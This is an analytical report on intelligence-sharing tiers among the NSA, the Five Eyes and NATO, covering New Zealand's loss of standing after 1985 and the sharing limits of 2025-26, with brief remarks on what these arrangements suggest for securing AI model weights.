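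The same official thought that politics rarely disrupted these relationships, partly because few senior people outside defence and intelligence in the partners' capitals knew about them. Similar secrecy has existed in the inner tier. David Lange, a former prime minister of New Zealand, said he learned how far his country was committed to an international electronic network only from a journalist's book.

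### The NSA's list of four levels

In October 2013 the Spanish newspaper El Mundo published material from an NSA document, leaked by Edward Snowden, that sorts countries into four levels of cooperation. Truthdig's *Spain and Many Others Are in Cahoots With the NSA* gives the document's title as "Sharing computer network operations cryptologic information with foreign partners". Computer network operations include breaking into other people's networks and defending one's own.

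| Level | States |
|---|---|
| Tier A, comprehensive cooperation | Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand |
| Tier B, focused cooperation | Austria, Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey |
| Limited cooperation | France, Israel, India and Pakistan, among others |
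| Exceptional cooperation | States that the United States considers hostile; no names published |

The published page shows only Tiers A and B. Information on the lower two levels comes from press accounts quoted in Statewatch's *EU-SPAIN-USA*. Those accounts count 19 countries in Tier B, but the page lists 20. The page is marked NOFORN, so the countries on it were not supposed to learn their tier.

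The page has no date, but it may have been several years old when it leaked. Its declassification date is in November 2029. The NSA's paper on Sweden cites a classification guide from January 2007 and has a declassification date exactly 25 years after that. If the undated page follows the same pattern, it relied on a guide from November 2004 and was written between then and early 2007. The pattern is not firm, since the papers on Norway and Germany also cite the 2007 guide but have later declassification dates.

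Tier A is the Second Parties. Tier B overlaps only partly with the 33 Third Parties of 2013. It includes Iceland, Luxembourg, Portugal and Switzerland, which are not among the 33, and leaves out 17 that are, including Finland, Romania and Singapore. The difference in dates may explain some of the mismatch.

The list doesn't follow NATO membership either. Austria and Switzerland are neutral and Sweden had not yet joined, but all three are in Tier B, one level above France, a founding member. France also belonged to the Fourteen Eyes, so its lower place can't mean that the United States shared little intelligence with it overall. The list ranks partners for only one activity, network operations. According to Copenhagen Post's *New NSA leak*, the document gives guidance on starting cooperation in that area, generally with countries that already have a signals intelligence relationship with the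 NSA.

We can only guess why France ranked so low. One reason may be the quarrel over the invasion of Iraq, which was still recent if the page does date from around 2005. Another may be that hacking techniques are unusually easy to turn against the country that shared them. France, Israel, India and Pakistan all have nuclear weapons (Israel does not confirm it) and pursue their own policies, so each might use a borrowed technique in ways Washington would dislike. Iceland has no army, so sharing with it is safer. But newspapers picked the four nuclear states from a longer list, and the pattern may not hold for the rest of it.

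Norway shows what focused cooperation could involve. In September 2011 its intelligence service told the NSA that it had a hacking capability. The NSA got the Norwegian service to share the resulting reports, and by 2013 was working towards a deeper exchange that would include selected data from the NSA's own hacking. This exchange was to focus on Russian politics and energy, and the sharing grew after Norway had shown that it had something to offer.

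For AI developers, this list may be a better guide than the UKUSA agreement, because stealing and protecting model weights both depend heavily on computer networks. A government using the list to decide who sees a test report on a developer's defences would share it with Austria before sharing it with France. That would be odd if the purpose were to reassure military allies, but reasonable if the main worry were that a reader might use the report to break in.

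### Why these five?

NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*, the web page that accompanies the declassified texts, attributes the partnership to bonds "forged in the heat of a world war" and decades of trust. The war partly explains which countries got in, because American codebreakers had already worked with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But Norwegians and French had also fought on the Allied side, and their countries stayed outside. The three Dominions had the added advantage of ties to Britain, which vouched for them.

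Capability is a second explanation. NSA's *The UKUSA SIGINT Relationship* (2006), written by an NSA liaison officer in London for the partnership's sixtieth anniversary, lists joint successes from watching the Soviet Union to exposing the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. An anniversary article is bound to be generous, but good results give both sides a reason to continue. They explain the line between the tiers less well. Norway was still a Third Party even though it supplied a fifth of the NSA's space collection and ranked among its top two foreign partners for technical signals intelligence.

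In James Igoe Walsh's account of West Germany, American money, staff and supervision made up for missing trust, which points to American dominance. Some evidence of this exists inside the Five Eyes too. The paper for Clinton says that some part of GCHQ existed "solely to satisfy NSA tasking", though the noun identifying that part is blacked out. But dominance fits the start of the alliance badly, because in 1946 the United States accepted a British veto over its dealings with outsiders and agreed to approach Australia through London, which is not how it treated West Germany.

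Srdjan Vucetic's website *The Five Eyes Book* (2024, since updated) outlines the chapters of *Beyond Five Eyes Intelligence* (2026), his book with Hager Ben Jaffel. They argue that intelligence cooperation helped Britain adjust to its decline and the United States to its new position as the leading Western power. This helps explain the 1946 terms, because Britain could still bargain with its empire's listening posts and connections. They also argue that services outside the five, including Sweden's and Germany's, helped create the practices on which the partnership came to rely. The 1954 arrangement for Sweden fits that argument, since the NSA and GCHQ had to divide the work between them to deal with a third service.

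History and British bargaining power seem to explain the membership best. The 1993 memorandum may be the best evidence of why the partnership lasted. By then the partners had mixed their staffs, connected their computers, and were exchanging too much for the NSA to list. Any government that left would have had to rebuild much of its own intelligence system. An agreement on the security of AI developers could start with the same five members, but in its first years it would not have this dependence to hold it together.

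A stronger ally can also use its partners' dependence to pressure them. Ben Jaffel and Vucetic write that President Donald Trump has tried to exploit the imbalance of power within the Five Eyes, at times threatening to punish partners that did not follow Washington's preferences. They expect intelligence staff to limit some of the disruption, because people who have worked together for years can resist or work around political interference. Tuinier and colleagues likewise stress the social ties between services. Such ties can probably reduce the effect of a threat, but New Zealand still lost some of the intelligence it received from the United States in the 1980s.

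## NATO members and partner nations

NATO can't rely on personal ties as much as the Five Eyes agencies can, which have placed staff in one another's offices for decades. NATO has 32 members, and most officials who read its documents will never meet the people who wrote them, so it relies on written rules. One set binds every member, and another governs what NATO gives its partner nations, the outside states that take part in its programmes and operations.

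### What members promise and what they get

A state that joins NATO also joins an agreement on the security of information. Finland's statute book, Suomen säädöskokoelma, contains the text. Each member promises to keep the information's original classification, to make every effort to safeguard the information, and to use it only for the purposes of the North Atlantic Treaty and decisions made under the treaty. No member may disclose the information outside NATO without the originator's consent. The agreement covers information that NATO produces, that a member gives to NATO, or that members give one another for a NATO programme or contract. It doesn't apply if Denmark tells Norway about a suspicious Russian trawler outside any such programme or contract.

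Members also follow common minimum standards. NATO's *Directive on the Security of Information* (2012) has four levels of classification: COSMIC TOP SECRET, NATO SECRET, NATO CONFIDENTIAL and NATO RESTRICTED. The United States has only three levels, with no equivalent of NATO RESTRICTED. Everyone who reads a COSMIC TOP SECRET document signs a record attached to it. A registry, the office that tracks such documents, keeps that record for ten years after destroying the document.

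Each government vets its own citizens, so every member depends on the others' vetting. Common standards give little protection when an official responsible for applying them is a spy. In February 2009 an Estonian court convicted Herman Simm of treason for passing secrets, including NATO's, to Russia. Simm had headed the security department of Estonia's defence ministry and overseen the country's handling of NATO documents.

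Documents with a NATO marking circulate fairly freely inside the alliance. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing*, written when NATO had 28 members, whoever holds NATO information decides who else in NATO may have it, unless the originator set limits when releasing it. Without such limits, a Spanish officer can pass a NATO SECRET plan to a cleared Polish colleague who needs it and does not have to ask the originator first.

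The rules for a member's own intelligence are much tighter. Nobody may put a national document into the NATO system without the originator's written consent. American officials may discuss a report marked "releasable to NATO" with NATO colleagues, but only the copies they release to NATO receive a NATO marking. The other copies remain under American control.

Membership therefore gives a state access to NATO's own information but no right to information held by other members. The United States can give Britain a satellite image of a Russian base and withhold it from Hungary without breaking any NATO rule. The NSA also broke no NATO rule by ranking France below Austria, which is not a member.

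### How a partner nation receives a document

NATO revised its security policy in 2020 and added a chapter, Enclosure H, on security in relation to non-NATO entities. Ukraine's security service posted a copy of the policy in February 2026, which suggests that it still applies (NATO, 2026). The policy refers readers to a separate directive for more detail. NATO replaced the 2012 version of that directive, also in 2020, so some details of the procedure have probably changed, but the 2012 version describes every stage of a request.

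Switzerland is a partner nation with soldiers in NATO's Kosovo force, KFOR. For Switzerland to receive a NATO CONFIDENTIAL assessment of unrest in northern Kosovo, for example, the North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat, must already have approved the operation and Switzerland's part in it.

Switzerland also needs a security agreement with NATO. The country names an authority to protect NATO's classified information, sets up a registry to log it, and checks the background of the staff who will read it, going back at least five years for most adults. NATO's security office inspects these arrangements before any classified information is exchanged. The Swiss government then certifies that each of these staff members has a clearance granted under requirements at least as strict as NATO's.

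Someone must now request the assessment from the body that issued it or, if NATO has already made it releasable to KFOR, from a military commander. The request must identify the assessment, specify which parts Switzerland should get and explain why. The issuing body then approves or refuses the release through the appropriate NATO committee, as the U.S. Department of Defense explains.

Committee members consult their own governments where national rules require it. The committee may vote in person or use the "silence procedure", under which a proposal passes if no member objects before a deadline. NATO committees work by consensus, so a single government can stop a release by objecting. The requester can take the request to a higher body and finally to the Council, where the objecting government also has a seat.

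If the committee agrees to release a document to Switzerland, it has to make sure that the document contains only what Switzerland needs to know. Staff write on the cover who approved the release, when, and on what conditions. An author who expects to share a document with KFOR can save time by putting "RELEASABLE to KFOR" under the classification from the start.

Going through these steps for every document would be slow, so for an activity the Council has approved, the committee can grant a "generic release", which covers a subject or a series of documents in advance, up to a stated classification. Switzerland could also ask for a NATO document unrelated to an approved activity, but NATO would have to consider it individually.

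NATO bodies record all information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above that they release to outsiders. They report these releases to a central registry in Brussels at least every six months, and any member government can ask the registry for details. Members can therefore check what has been released, but it may be months too late to object.

### When there is no security agreement

A security agreement takes time to negotiate, and an operation may begin before it is ready. A government can then sign NATO's Security Assurance form, a single page with an annex of minimum standards. An authorised official fills in the name of the operation or programme and makes five promises:

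- to protect the information as the annex requires
- to give it only to cleared people with a need-to-know
- to use it only for the purpose for which NATO provided it
- not to pass it to a third party without the originator's prior written approval
- to keep following the annex after the operation or programme ends

NATO members make much the same promises as a government that signs the form. The main difference in wording is the permitted purpose: a member may use NATO information for anything the treaty covers, while a government that signs the form may use it only for one named activity. Members also sit on the committees that decide what other states receive. NATO's tiers therefore depend less on what a state promises than on how much NATO has checked and how widely the state may use the information.

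Partners that have only signed the form can see fewer documents than those with a full agreement and an inspection, presumably because a signature gives NATO less assurance. In a multinational task force, they can normally receive nothing above NATO CONFIDENTIAL. NATO allows an exception for NATO SECRET information that supports a specific operational need, such as protecting the troops, if that need has been endorsed by the Council or by the Military Committee, which represents the members' defence chiefs. Only members can receive COSMIC TOP SECRET information.

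A member can also sponsor a partner that has no security agreement with NATO. If Germany had a bilateral security agreement with Chile, Chile could promise NATO, through Germany, to protect NATO's information at least as strictly as it already had to protect Germany's. Alternatively, Germany could assure NATO that Chile had a proper security system. Either way, the other members would rely on Germany's knowledge of Chile, although Germany might judge Chile generously if it badly wanted Chilean troops.

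Sponsorship could also suit AI developers. If Britain had examined an American developer's defences, it could vouch for them to the Netherlands without sharing a test report that might help a thief. But the Dutch would have to trust Britain's competence and its willingness to report bad news about an American company.

### Sharing in the field

NATO's rules for task forces are meant to protect partner troops' lives without giving them access to the whole system. A commander should withhold operational information that could affect the lives of the force's personnel "only in the most exceptional circumstances". The Military Committee can let officers close to the fighting decide on urgent releases. For example, an officer with this authority who learns of an ambush on a road that a partner's patrol is using can warn the patrol even if the report isn't marked for release to the force. The officer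 must then promptly tell the Military Committee, which decides whether such releases may continue.

Everyday access is far more limited. Partner officers may enter NATO's secure areas only with an escort and may not use the networks that process NATO secrets. They may attend a briefing only after someone has approved its contents for release. When Finland was still a partner, a Finnish major serving at a headquarters in Kabul would have needed an escort to enter rooms where a Danish major worked every day.

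It is hard to tell how well the emergency rule worked. The Pentagon's inspector general found delays in Afghanistan, but they involved American intelligence, which NATO can't release without American consent.

### Encryption and other rising requirements

The conditions for a partner nation become stricter as the classification rises. Under the 2012 directive, for example, one NATO member can approve a partner's encryption system for the two lower levels. Only the Military Committee can approve one for NATO SECRET, so a close relationship with a single member is not enough.

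| Level | Storage | Delivery on paper | Who must approve the encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO RESTRICTED | Locked desk, cabinet or controlled room | Authorised post | A NATO member or the Military Committee |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL | Security container with an approved lock | Official courier or diplomatic bag | A NATO member or the Military Committee |
| NATO SECRET | Security container with an approved lock; numbered copies | Official courier or diplomatic bag | The Military Committee only |

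In exceptional circumstances, a partner may send NATO RESTRICTED information unencrypted over public networks if speed is essential and no encryption is available. The higher levels have no such exception. NATO would have to add further measures to its ordinary standards for outsiders before releasing any COSMIC TOP SECRET information.

### Access that depends on the operation

NATO usually decides which documents to release to a partner based on what the partner is doing with NATO at the time, rather than on how close the two are overall. NATO led forces in Bosnia from 1995, in Kosovo from 1999 and in Afghanistan from 2003, each with a different group of partners. A state with troops in Afghanistan but not in Kosovo could receive documents marked for the Afghanistan force without having access to those marked for the Kosovo force.

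Originators can also limit a release to certain countries within a group. One of NATO's sample markings for documents from the Partnership for Peace, its main programme for European and Central Asian partners, reads "SWEDEN AND SWITZERLAND ONLY".

Another sample marking is for documents of the Euro-Atlantic Partnership Council, a forum of NATO members and partners that included Russia and Belarus in 2012. These documents could be marked NATO/EAPC RESTRICTED. The sample adds "RELEASABLE TO AUSTRALIA" because Australia belongs to the Five Eyes but didn't belong to this forum. In principle, a Russian official could therefore have been eligible to see a document that an Australian could see only with additional permission. This doesn't show that NATO trusted Russia more, because RESTRICTED is the lowest classification level and the forum's documents concerned work in which Russia took part.

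Membership of one trusted group doesn't guarantee access to another's secrets. NATO has a separate agreement for sharing classified information with the European Union. Under the 2012 rules, an EU country outside NATO could receive NATO documents through the EU only if it had joined the Partnership for Peace and had a valid security agreement with NATO. Cyprus belonged to the EU but not to the Partnership for Peace, so it couldn't receive them. Its exclusion had more to do with its dispute with Turkey, a NATO member that doesn't recognise the Cypriot government, than with how well it protected classified documents.

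### What changed for Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden were partner nations for almost thirty years before they became members. Both joined the Partnership for Peace in 1994 and later sent soldiers to Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan. In 2014 NATO made them "enhanced opportunities" partners, along with Australia, Georgia and Jordan (Ukraine followed in 2020). The status brought closer consultation and more joint activities, so they presumably received more documents, but NATO's rules for releasing information to partners still applied.

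Within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, NATO had brought Finland and Sweden into its consultations on the war and was sharing more information with them. They applied for membership in May. After NATO members signed the accession protocols in July, the two countries could attend many NATO meetings as invitees but had no part in the decisions. Finland became a member on April 4, 2023, and Sweden on March 7, 2024.

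As NATO members, Finland and Sweden no longer need a special release for each NATO document or series. A Finnish officer with the right clearance and a need-to-know can receive NATO information, including COSMIC TOP SECRET, on the same basis as a Norwegian officer. Both countries also sit on the committees that approve releases, so Sweden, which once needed those committees' approval, can now block a release to Switzerland.

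When Finland and Sweden joined NATO, their biggest practical gain was probably access to the plans for defending members' territory. As partners, they had received information mainly for the activities they joined, and partners are not part of the alliance's mutual defence commitment. Now that they are members, they need to know how NATO would defend them and must help prepare the plans.

Finland and Sweden's access to other members' national intelligence probably changed less when they joined NATO. Sweden had already worked with the NSA for seventy years by then. But as members, both countries are now covered by the American marking REL TO USA, NATO, so an American official writing a report for the whole alliance no longer has to add FIN and SWE to the marking.

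### NATO's cooperation with Russia

NATO extended its sharing furthest when it worked with Russia. Russian troops served alongside NATO's in Bosnia from 1996 and in Kosovo from 1999, and left both in 2003. The two sides set up a joint council in 1997 and replaced it in 2002 with the NATO-Russia Council, where they worked together on issues such as terrorism, Afghan drug trafficking and tracking possibly hijacked aircraft.

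Some of this work evidently involved classified information, or at least NATO expected it to. NATO's 2012 directive includes the sample marking NATO/RUSSIA CONFIDENTIAL, for information created within their cooperation. Russia received no general access to NATO documents at that level.

NATO meanwhile continued to guard against Russian spies. The same directive normally bars couriers carrying NATO documents classified CONFIDENTIAL or above from travelling through or over a non-member whose intelligence services target the alliance. It doesn't name any country, but Simm's conviction three years earlier had shown that Russia's services targeted NATO. NATO then expelled two Russian diplomats, yet the cooperation went on. Both sides could apparently accept some espionage while they still shared goals in Afghanistan and in European airspace.

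In April 2014, NATO suspended all practical civilian and military cooperation with Russia because of its seizure of Crimea, but left the council open for political talks. In October 2021, NATO expelled eight members of Russia's mission, calling them undeclared intelligence officers, and Russia responded by suspending the mission's work. The council last met in January 2022, six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

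## New Zealand after 1985 and the intelligence limits of 2025 and 2026

NATO could suspend practical cooperation with Russia in 2014 without disrupting its own work, because Russia had always been an outsider. It is much harder to cut off a state whose staff, equipment and reports are mixed with those of its partners. New Zealand is the best-documented case of a close ally that lost part of its access. Since early 2025 several governments, including the US government, have reportedly limited what they share with a friendly state.

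### Why New Zealand lost its standing

David Lange's Labour Party won the New Zealand election of July 1984 on an anti-nuclear platform. The new government would admit a warship only if it was neither nuclear-powered nor nuclear-armed. The US Navy never confirmed or denied that a ship carried nuclear weapons, so in effect the policy kept out the whole fleet. On February 4, 1985, New Zealand refused a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan. According to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to NZ*, the Americans had hoped that New Zealand would admit an ageing ship that was unlikely to be carrying nuclear weapons.

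New Zealand mattered little to American military plans, but other countries might copy it. In a memo of February 21 among the Reagan Library's *ANZUS* papers, Secretary of State George Shultz told President Ronald Reagan that the proposed cuts were unlikely by themselves to change New Zealand's policy. (ANZUS is the defence treaty that Australia, New Zealand and the United States signed in 1951.) Shultz wanted the cuts mainly as a signal to allies whose ports the United States needed more. He also worried that an excessive, petulant response might help Lange at home and upset Australia, a far more important ally.

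*United States Policy toward the New Zealand Government* (White House, 1985), which Reagan approved, curtailed military and other ANZUS-related ties until New Zealand changed its own policy. It ruled out economic sanctions and left open the possibility that New Zealand, an old ally, would return.

None of these papers suggests that New Zealand had leaked secrets or would use them against the United States. A state expects three things from a recipient, and New Zealand failed only to give something in return. The Americans counted port visits, which Lange had stopped, as part of New Zealand's contribution.

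### What the United States cut

By February 14 the Pentagon had listed 47 exercises, visits, exchanges and other dealings with New Zealand in a document that is also in the Reagan Library files. The Pentagon proposed to cancel or restructure most of them, even a summer exchange of three midshipmen. New Zealand officers already on American courses could finish them. Nine New Zealanders serving with American forces could finish their tours, but the Pentagon would leave their posts empty afterwards.

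Officials were more cautious about bodies that involved all the Five Eyes countries. They set aside for further study a board that maintained shared communications manuals and a research programme covering ten fields, from radar to chemical defence. They also wanted to see a study by the intelligence agencies before deciding on New Zealand's eligibility for classified military information, which went up to Top Secret for military intelligence and combined operations.

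Most of the papers on intelligence are still hard to get. A 2017 review left many of those in another Reagan Library folder closed, including a 12-page draft on exchanges. The open papers show that the United States cut intelligence cooperation, but not by how much. Reagan's directive of October 21, 1985, *U.S. Policy on the New Zealand Port Access Issue* (National Security Council, 1985), kept the "adjustments" in military and intelligence cooperation in place. It also moved New Zealand down a tier for arms sales and export licences. New Zealand lost the "special relationship" of a very close ally, and officials were to treat it like other friendly nations with which the United States shared important security interests.

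### What continued through signals intelligence

New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), stayed in the Five Eyes network. The best evidence is its annual report for 1985-86, which covers the months after the cuts. Former prime minister Lange had kept copy number 1 of 16, which should have gone back to the GCSB, and a newspaper found it among his private papers after his death in 2005. A leaked American embassy cable, published in Scoop's *Lange's Last Laugh* (2006), treats the report as genuine and says it details cooperation with the NSA.

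According to the NZ Herald's summary of the report, the flow of American intelligence fell, but the GCSB kept significant links with American agencies. The total number of intelligence reports from overseas rose by 33 percent on the previous year. New Zealand was not necessarily better informed, because the number of reports doesn't measure their value. Colin Hanson, the GCSB's director, described relations as a mixture of "official cautiousness and private cordiality".

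New Zealand also kept contributing. *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (Filer, 2019) cites the same report's figure of 165,174 messages that one GCSB station intercepted that year. The targets included French, Soviet, Japanese and Argentine communications. Some were of little direct interest to New Zealand, but the GCSB shared the intercepts with its allies. After French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland in July 1985, five months after the cuts, the GCSB still asked the NSA and GCHQ to monitor certain telephone numbers in Paris.

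Some military contact survived too. Wilson's October 1989 newspaper report, *‘U.S. links continue’*, describes declassified American documents that showed continuing low-level cooperation. Sources in New Zealand's defence ministry replied that nobody had ever said all the links were cut.

### Official papers and later accounts

Participants and historians have described the break quite differently. Cronic writes in *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* that the United States ended all intelligence sharing, but the GCSB's report contradicts this. A Time magazine report from the period was more accurate in listing "some intelligence sharing" among the cuts, and NZHistory says that Washington severed "visible" ties. Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia, says in *Nuclear-free New Zealand* that the GCSB remained in the five-nation network after the official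 suspension of security cooperation.

Several of the best-known details come from memory. In a draft history written after retiring, Hanson recalled "powerful voices in Washington" that would have ended intelligence ties altogether. In Hanson's account, senior officials such as Lincoln Faurer, then director of the NSA, argued strongly against damaging the five-nation arrangement. This is plausible, since the NSA would have lost intercepts, and it fits the Pentagon's caution about five-nation bodies. But Hanson had built the GCSB and had reason to stress how highly the Americans valued it. Filer also repeats a claim, made by sources for a university thesis, that the NSA asked the other partners to remove American material from what they sent to New Zealand. The third-party rule would allow this, but the American papers that could confirm it are not open.

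Another account was written at the time but is second-hand. In March 1986 David Caygill, a minister in Lange's government, wrote to Lange about a lunch with the American ambassador, Paul Cleveland. Cleveland had said that the five countries had not spied on one another until then, but that the United States would not be able to trust New Zealand if it went ahead with its policies. Caygill took this as a threat to start spying on New Zealand. Lange's chief of staff had lunch with the ambassador two weeks later and came away with the same impression. The letters are good evidence of what the New Zealanders understood, but the ambassador may have meant something milder.

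The most contested claim concerns the period before the break. Drawing on interviews with staff, the journalist Nicky Hager says in the chapter posted as FAS's *Chapter One* that in 1984 an NSA employee worked on the GCSB's top floor, next to the director. Such postings are routine in the Five Eyes. The serious allegations are that the officer did not answer to New Zealand's government and that Prime Minister Lange did not know about the posting.

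### How New Zealand recovered

The reduced status lasted for decades, and New Zealand never gave up its policy. It passed the ban into law in 1987. ADST, an oral history project for American diplomats, says the sanctions stayed in place for more than 25 years.

New Zealand regained its standing by contributing in another way. The National Bureau of Asian Research (2014), an American institute, traces the improvement to the early 2000s, when New Zealand sent special forces to Afghanistan. In August 2005 the United States let it join a naval exercise off Singapore. AFP's *US Signals Thaw In 20-Year Military Standoff With New Zealand* (2005) reported this as an exception to a 20-year freeze, and American officials would not say whether it meant anything more. In the institute's view, relations were nearly back to normal when a New Zealand naval ship arrived at the American base in Hawaii in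 June 2014. In 2016 New Zealand's prime minister, John Key, approved a visit by the destroyer USS Sampson, the first American warship to visit since the ban became law.

It is harder to say when intelligence ties recovered, because much of the signals work never stopped. The American marking code ACGU, which leaves out New Zealand, may be a remnant of the old distinction.

Shultz had predicted that the American punishment wouldn't change New Zealand's policy, and it didn't. No other ally closed its ports in the same way, but we can't know whether the punishment deterred any of them. According to an Australian document quoted by the NZ Herald, several NATO and Southeast Asian governments disliked New Zealand's policy but thought the Americans had overreacted.

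### Four cases from 2025

The recent limits are much narrower than those of 1985, and far less of the evidence comes from official papers.

| Limit | What it covered | Who confirmed it | Which expectation was in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pause for Ukraine, March 2025 | Intelligence support for Ukraine | The CIA's director, in public | Apparently none |
| American order, July 2025 | Information on the Russia-Ukraine peace talks | Unnamed American officials | Perhaps that allies would not use it against American aims |
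| Dutch selectivity, October 2025 | Some intelligence for the United States | Heads of the Dutch services, in public | That the United States would not misuse it |
| British limits, reported November 2025 | Intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean | Unnamed sources; the American secretary of state denied it | That the United States would not misuse it |

CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed the pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine on March 5, 2025. The United States agreed to lift it on March 11, after talks with Ukrainian officials in Saudi Arabia. The pause was apparently meant to push Ukraine into negotiations, but it did more lasting damage than its length suggests. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (September 2026) says that intelligence cooperation has reportedly improved since then, but that Ukraine and its allies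 now know the United States can withdraw it at any time.

In July 2025, the United States limited what it shared with its innermost tier of allies. CBS News reported on August 21 that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had signed a directive on July 20 withholding information about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks from the other Five Eyes members. Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025) adds that the directive marked everything on the talks NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) unless it was already public. The directive did not cover operational military intelligence, including what the United States gave Ukraine's armed forces.

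All the accounts of the order, including Kyiv Independent's *Trump's intelligence chief ordered halt to intelligence sharing on Russia-Ukraine peace talks* (2025), rely on CBS's unnamed intelligence sources. A year later the Atlantic Council still called the order an allegation. If the reports are right, the most likely reason is that Britain and others had strong views on the talks and might have used the information to influence them. But the order may not have reflected distrust of allies in particular, since according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) it also restricted sharing between American agencies. Banco and Landay's Reuters report, *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (2026), similarly found that sharing with Congress and across the federal government had slowed and at times stopped. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and Jay Clayton succeeded her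 that summer.

The other two cases ran in the opposite direction. In October 2025 the heads of the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services said publicly that they had become more selective about what they told the Americans. *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (Atlantic Council, March 2026) says the head of the military service feared that the United States might use shared intelligence to violate human rights. This is the best-confirmed allied limit because the people responsible announced it, but they did not say which information they were holding back.

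Britain reportedly stopped sharing one kind of intelligence with the United States, but the report is disputed. Britain had helped the US Coast Guard find boats suspected of carrying drugs so that crews could stop and search them. In September 2025 American forces began destroying such boats instead, killing people on board. CNN reported on November 11 that Britain had stopped supplying intelligence on the boats because it believed the strikes were illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false the next day. The Atlantic Council's March article says that Britain, Canada and Colombia "may have" stopped or adjusted their sharing, while its September article says that Britain and Canada reportedly halted it.

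The worry was how the United States would use Dutch and British secrets. Nobody seems to have accused it of leaking them. The danger to Britain was legal, and Just Security recounts the argument that a state that keeps supplying information for unlawful strikes could be acting unlawfully itself. The United States had also changed how it used the intelligence after the arrangement began. If the purpose limit in the General Security Agreement of 1961 covered these reports, British officials could argue that intelligence given for an arrest could not be used for an airstrike.

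### Do allies lose topics or membership?

In all these cases, the state that lost access remained in its group. New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes when the United States suspended its obligation to defend the country. The July 2025 order, if it existed, withheld intelligence from Britain on only one subject, and Britain's limit on intelligence sharing in the Caribbean covered only one kind of target.

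New Zealand's demotion went well beyond a single topic, though. A dispute about ships affected exercises, training, visits, arms sales and part of the intelligence exchange, with an exception for signals intelligence. The pause for Ukraine was also broad, although it lasted only days. So the claim that states lose access on particular topics but keep their membership is right about membership, but only the narrower disputes of 2025 support the part about topics.

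Partners probably avoid expulsion because it would hurt both sides. The United States would have lost the GCSB's intercepts, and Britain and Australia would have had to rearrange work they shared with New Zealand. A limited cut also leaves room for a return, as the White House wanted in 1985. Political disputes between intelligence partners often end when governments change. Rogan (2026) predicted this for Britain and Israel in an American opinion column, *Election over, Israel-UK intelligence cooperation will thrive again*, in October 2026, when their relations were at a low point.

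The evidence favours this view somewhat more than it should, because a limit on one subject can leak to a newspaper, while two services might let a whole relationship decline without anyone outside noticing. Expulsion is also conceivable. *Trashing the Five Eyes alliance would be very foolish*, a Washington Examiner column, argues against a proposal by Mark Dubowitz, who heads a Washington think tank. It quotes him as saying that the United States gets "diminishing value from four partners" and should rebuild the alliance around those that deliver more. New Zealand lost its rank over the same complaint about reciprocity, but Dubowitz makes it against all four partners.

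### How far a junior partner can restrict the United States

Originator control gives a small state the same right as a large one to withhold intelligence it has collected. The Dutch statements show that allies use this right even against the United States. The right doesn't let them pass on American intelligence that the United States is withholding from another country. In February 1985 Australia's foreign minister, Bill Hayden, insisted that Australia had the right to keep sharing intelligence with New Zealand. That right could cover Australia's own material, but not American reports that Australia had promised to keep to itself.

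Hayden also showed that a junior partner can gain leverage by hosting facilities its ally needs. On February 13, 1985, he said that if the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Australia, two of the most important American facilities anywhere would have to close. Both were jointly run bases on Australian soil, and Australian governments had always insisted on full access to their work. The next day Hayden denied having made a threat and called the remark a simple statement of operational fact. The American embassy thought this was as close to a retraction as it had seen from him in recent times. But Hayden repeated the substance of the remark, and the United States did not cut Australia off.

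New Zealand had no such bases to bargain with, which may be part of the reason it fared so differently from Australia. Australia had also kept its ports open to the US Navy. New Zealand closed its own, but the United States could easily do without them and punished New Zealand for the decision.

Withholding intelligence can protect a junior partner's conscience or legal position without changing what the senior partner does. Rubio said nothing had impeded the American operation in the Caribbean, and the strikes went on. A British limit would have kept Britain out of the strikes, which may have been all that British officials wanted. To stop an operation, a partner would need to hold something the United States could not get elsewhere. It would also have to accept that the United States might withhold intelligence in return, and most allies depend on American intelligence more than the United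 States depends on theirs.

This dependence may explain why neither of the Atlantic Council's articles lists a Danish limit on sharing intelligence with the United States, although Denmark has more reason for distrust than most countries. President Donald Trump has repeatedly demanded control of Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. Denmark's military intelligence service wrote in December 2025 that the United States no longer ruled out using military force, even against allies. Denmark may have judged that a limit would do it too much harm, or it may have imposed one without disclosing it.

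### Allies build their own sources

A less confrontational response is to rely less on the United States, as New Zealand did after 1985. The government gave the GCSB more money and staff, and in 1987 it decided to build a station for intercepting satellite communications, partly to make the country less dependent on others. The station opened at Waihopai in 1989.

The Atlantic Council's September article describes a similar trend today. Sweden's parliament has approved the legal changes needed for a new civilian foreign intelligence agency. Japan is creating its first central intelligence body since the Second World War. Some Australian experts want a classified audit of where their country depends on Washington. The Gulf states have reportedly shared more with one another since the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, apparently without warning them. Intelligence Online's *Blaise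 Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026) reports that the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, is looking for new partners to reduce British dependence on American data.

Distrust of the United States is only one cause of these changes. Sweden is also responding to the war in Ukraine, and Japan has long had weak espionage laws. The European Commission's plan to combine more of the intelligence that member states already hold predates the boat strikes by years, and Just Security also treats distrust as only one of its causes. The Atlantic Council finds that working-level cooperation within the Five Eyes appears to continue. The changes will take years, so most allies will keep using American intelligence while they prepare for the possibility of losing it.

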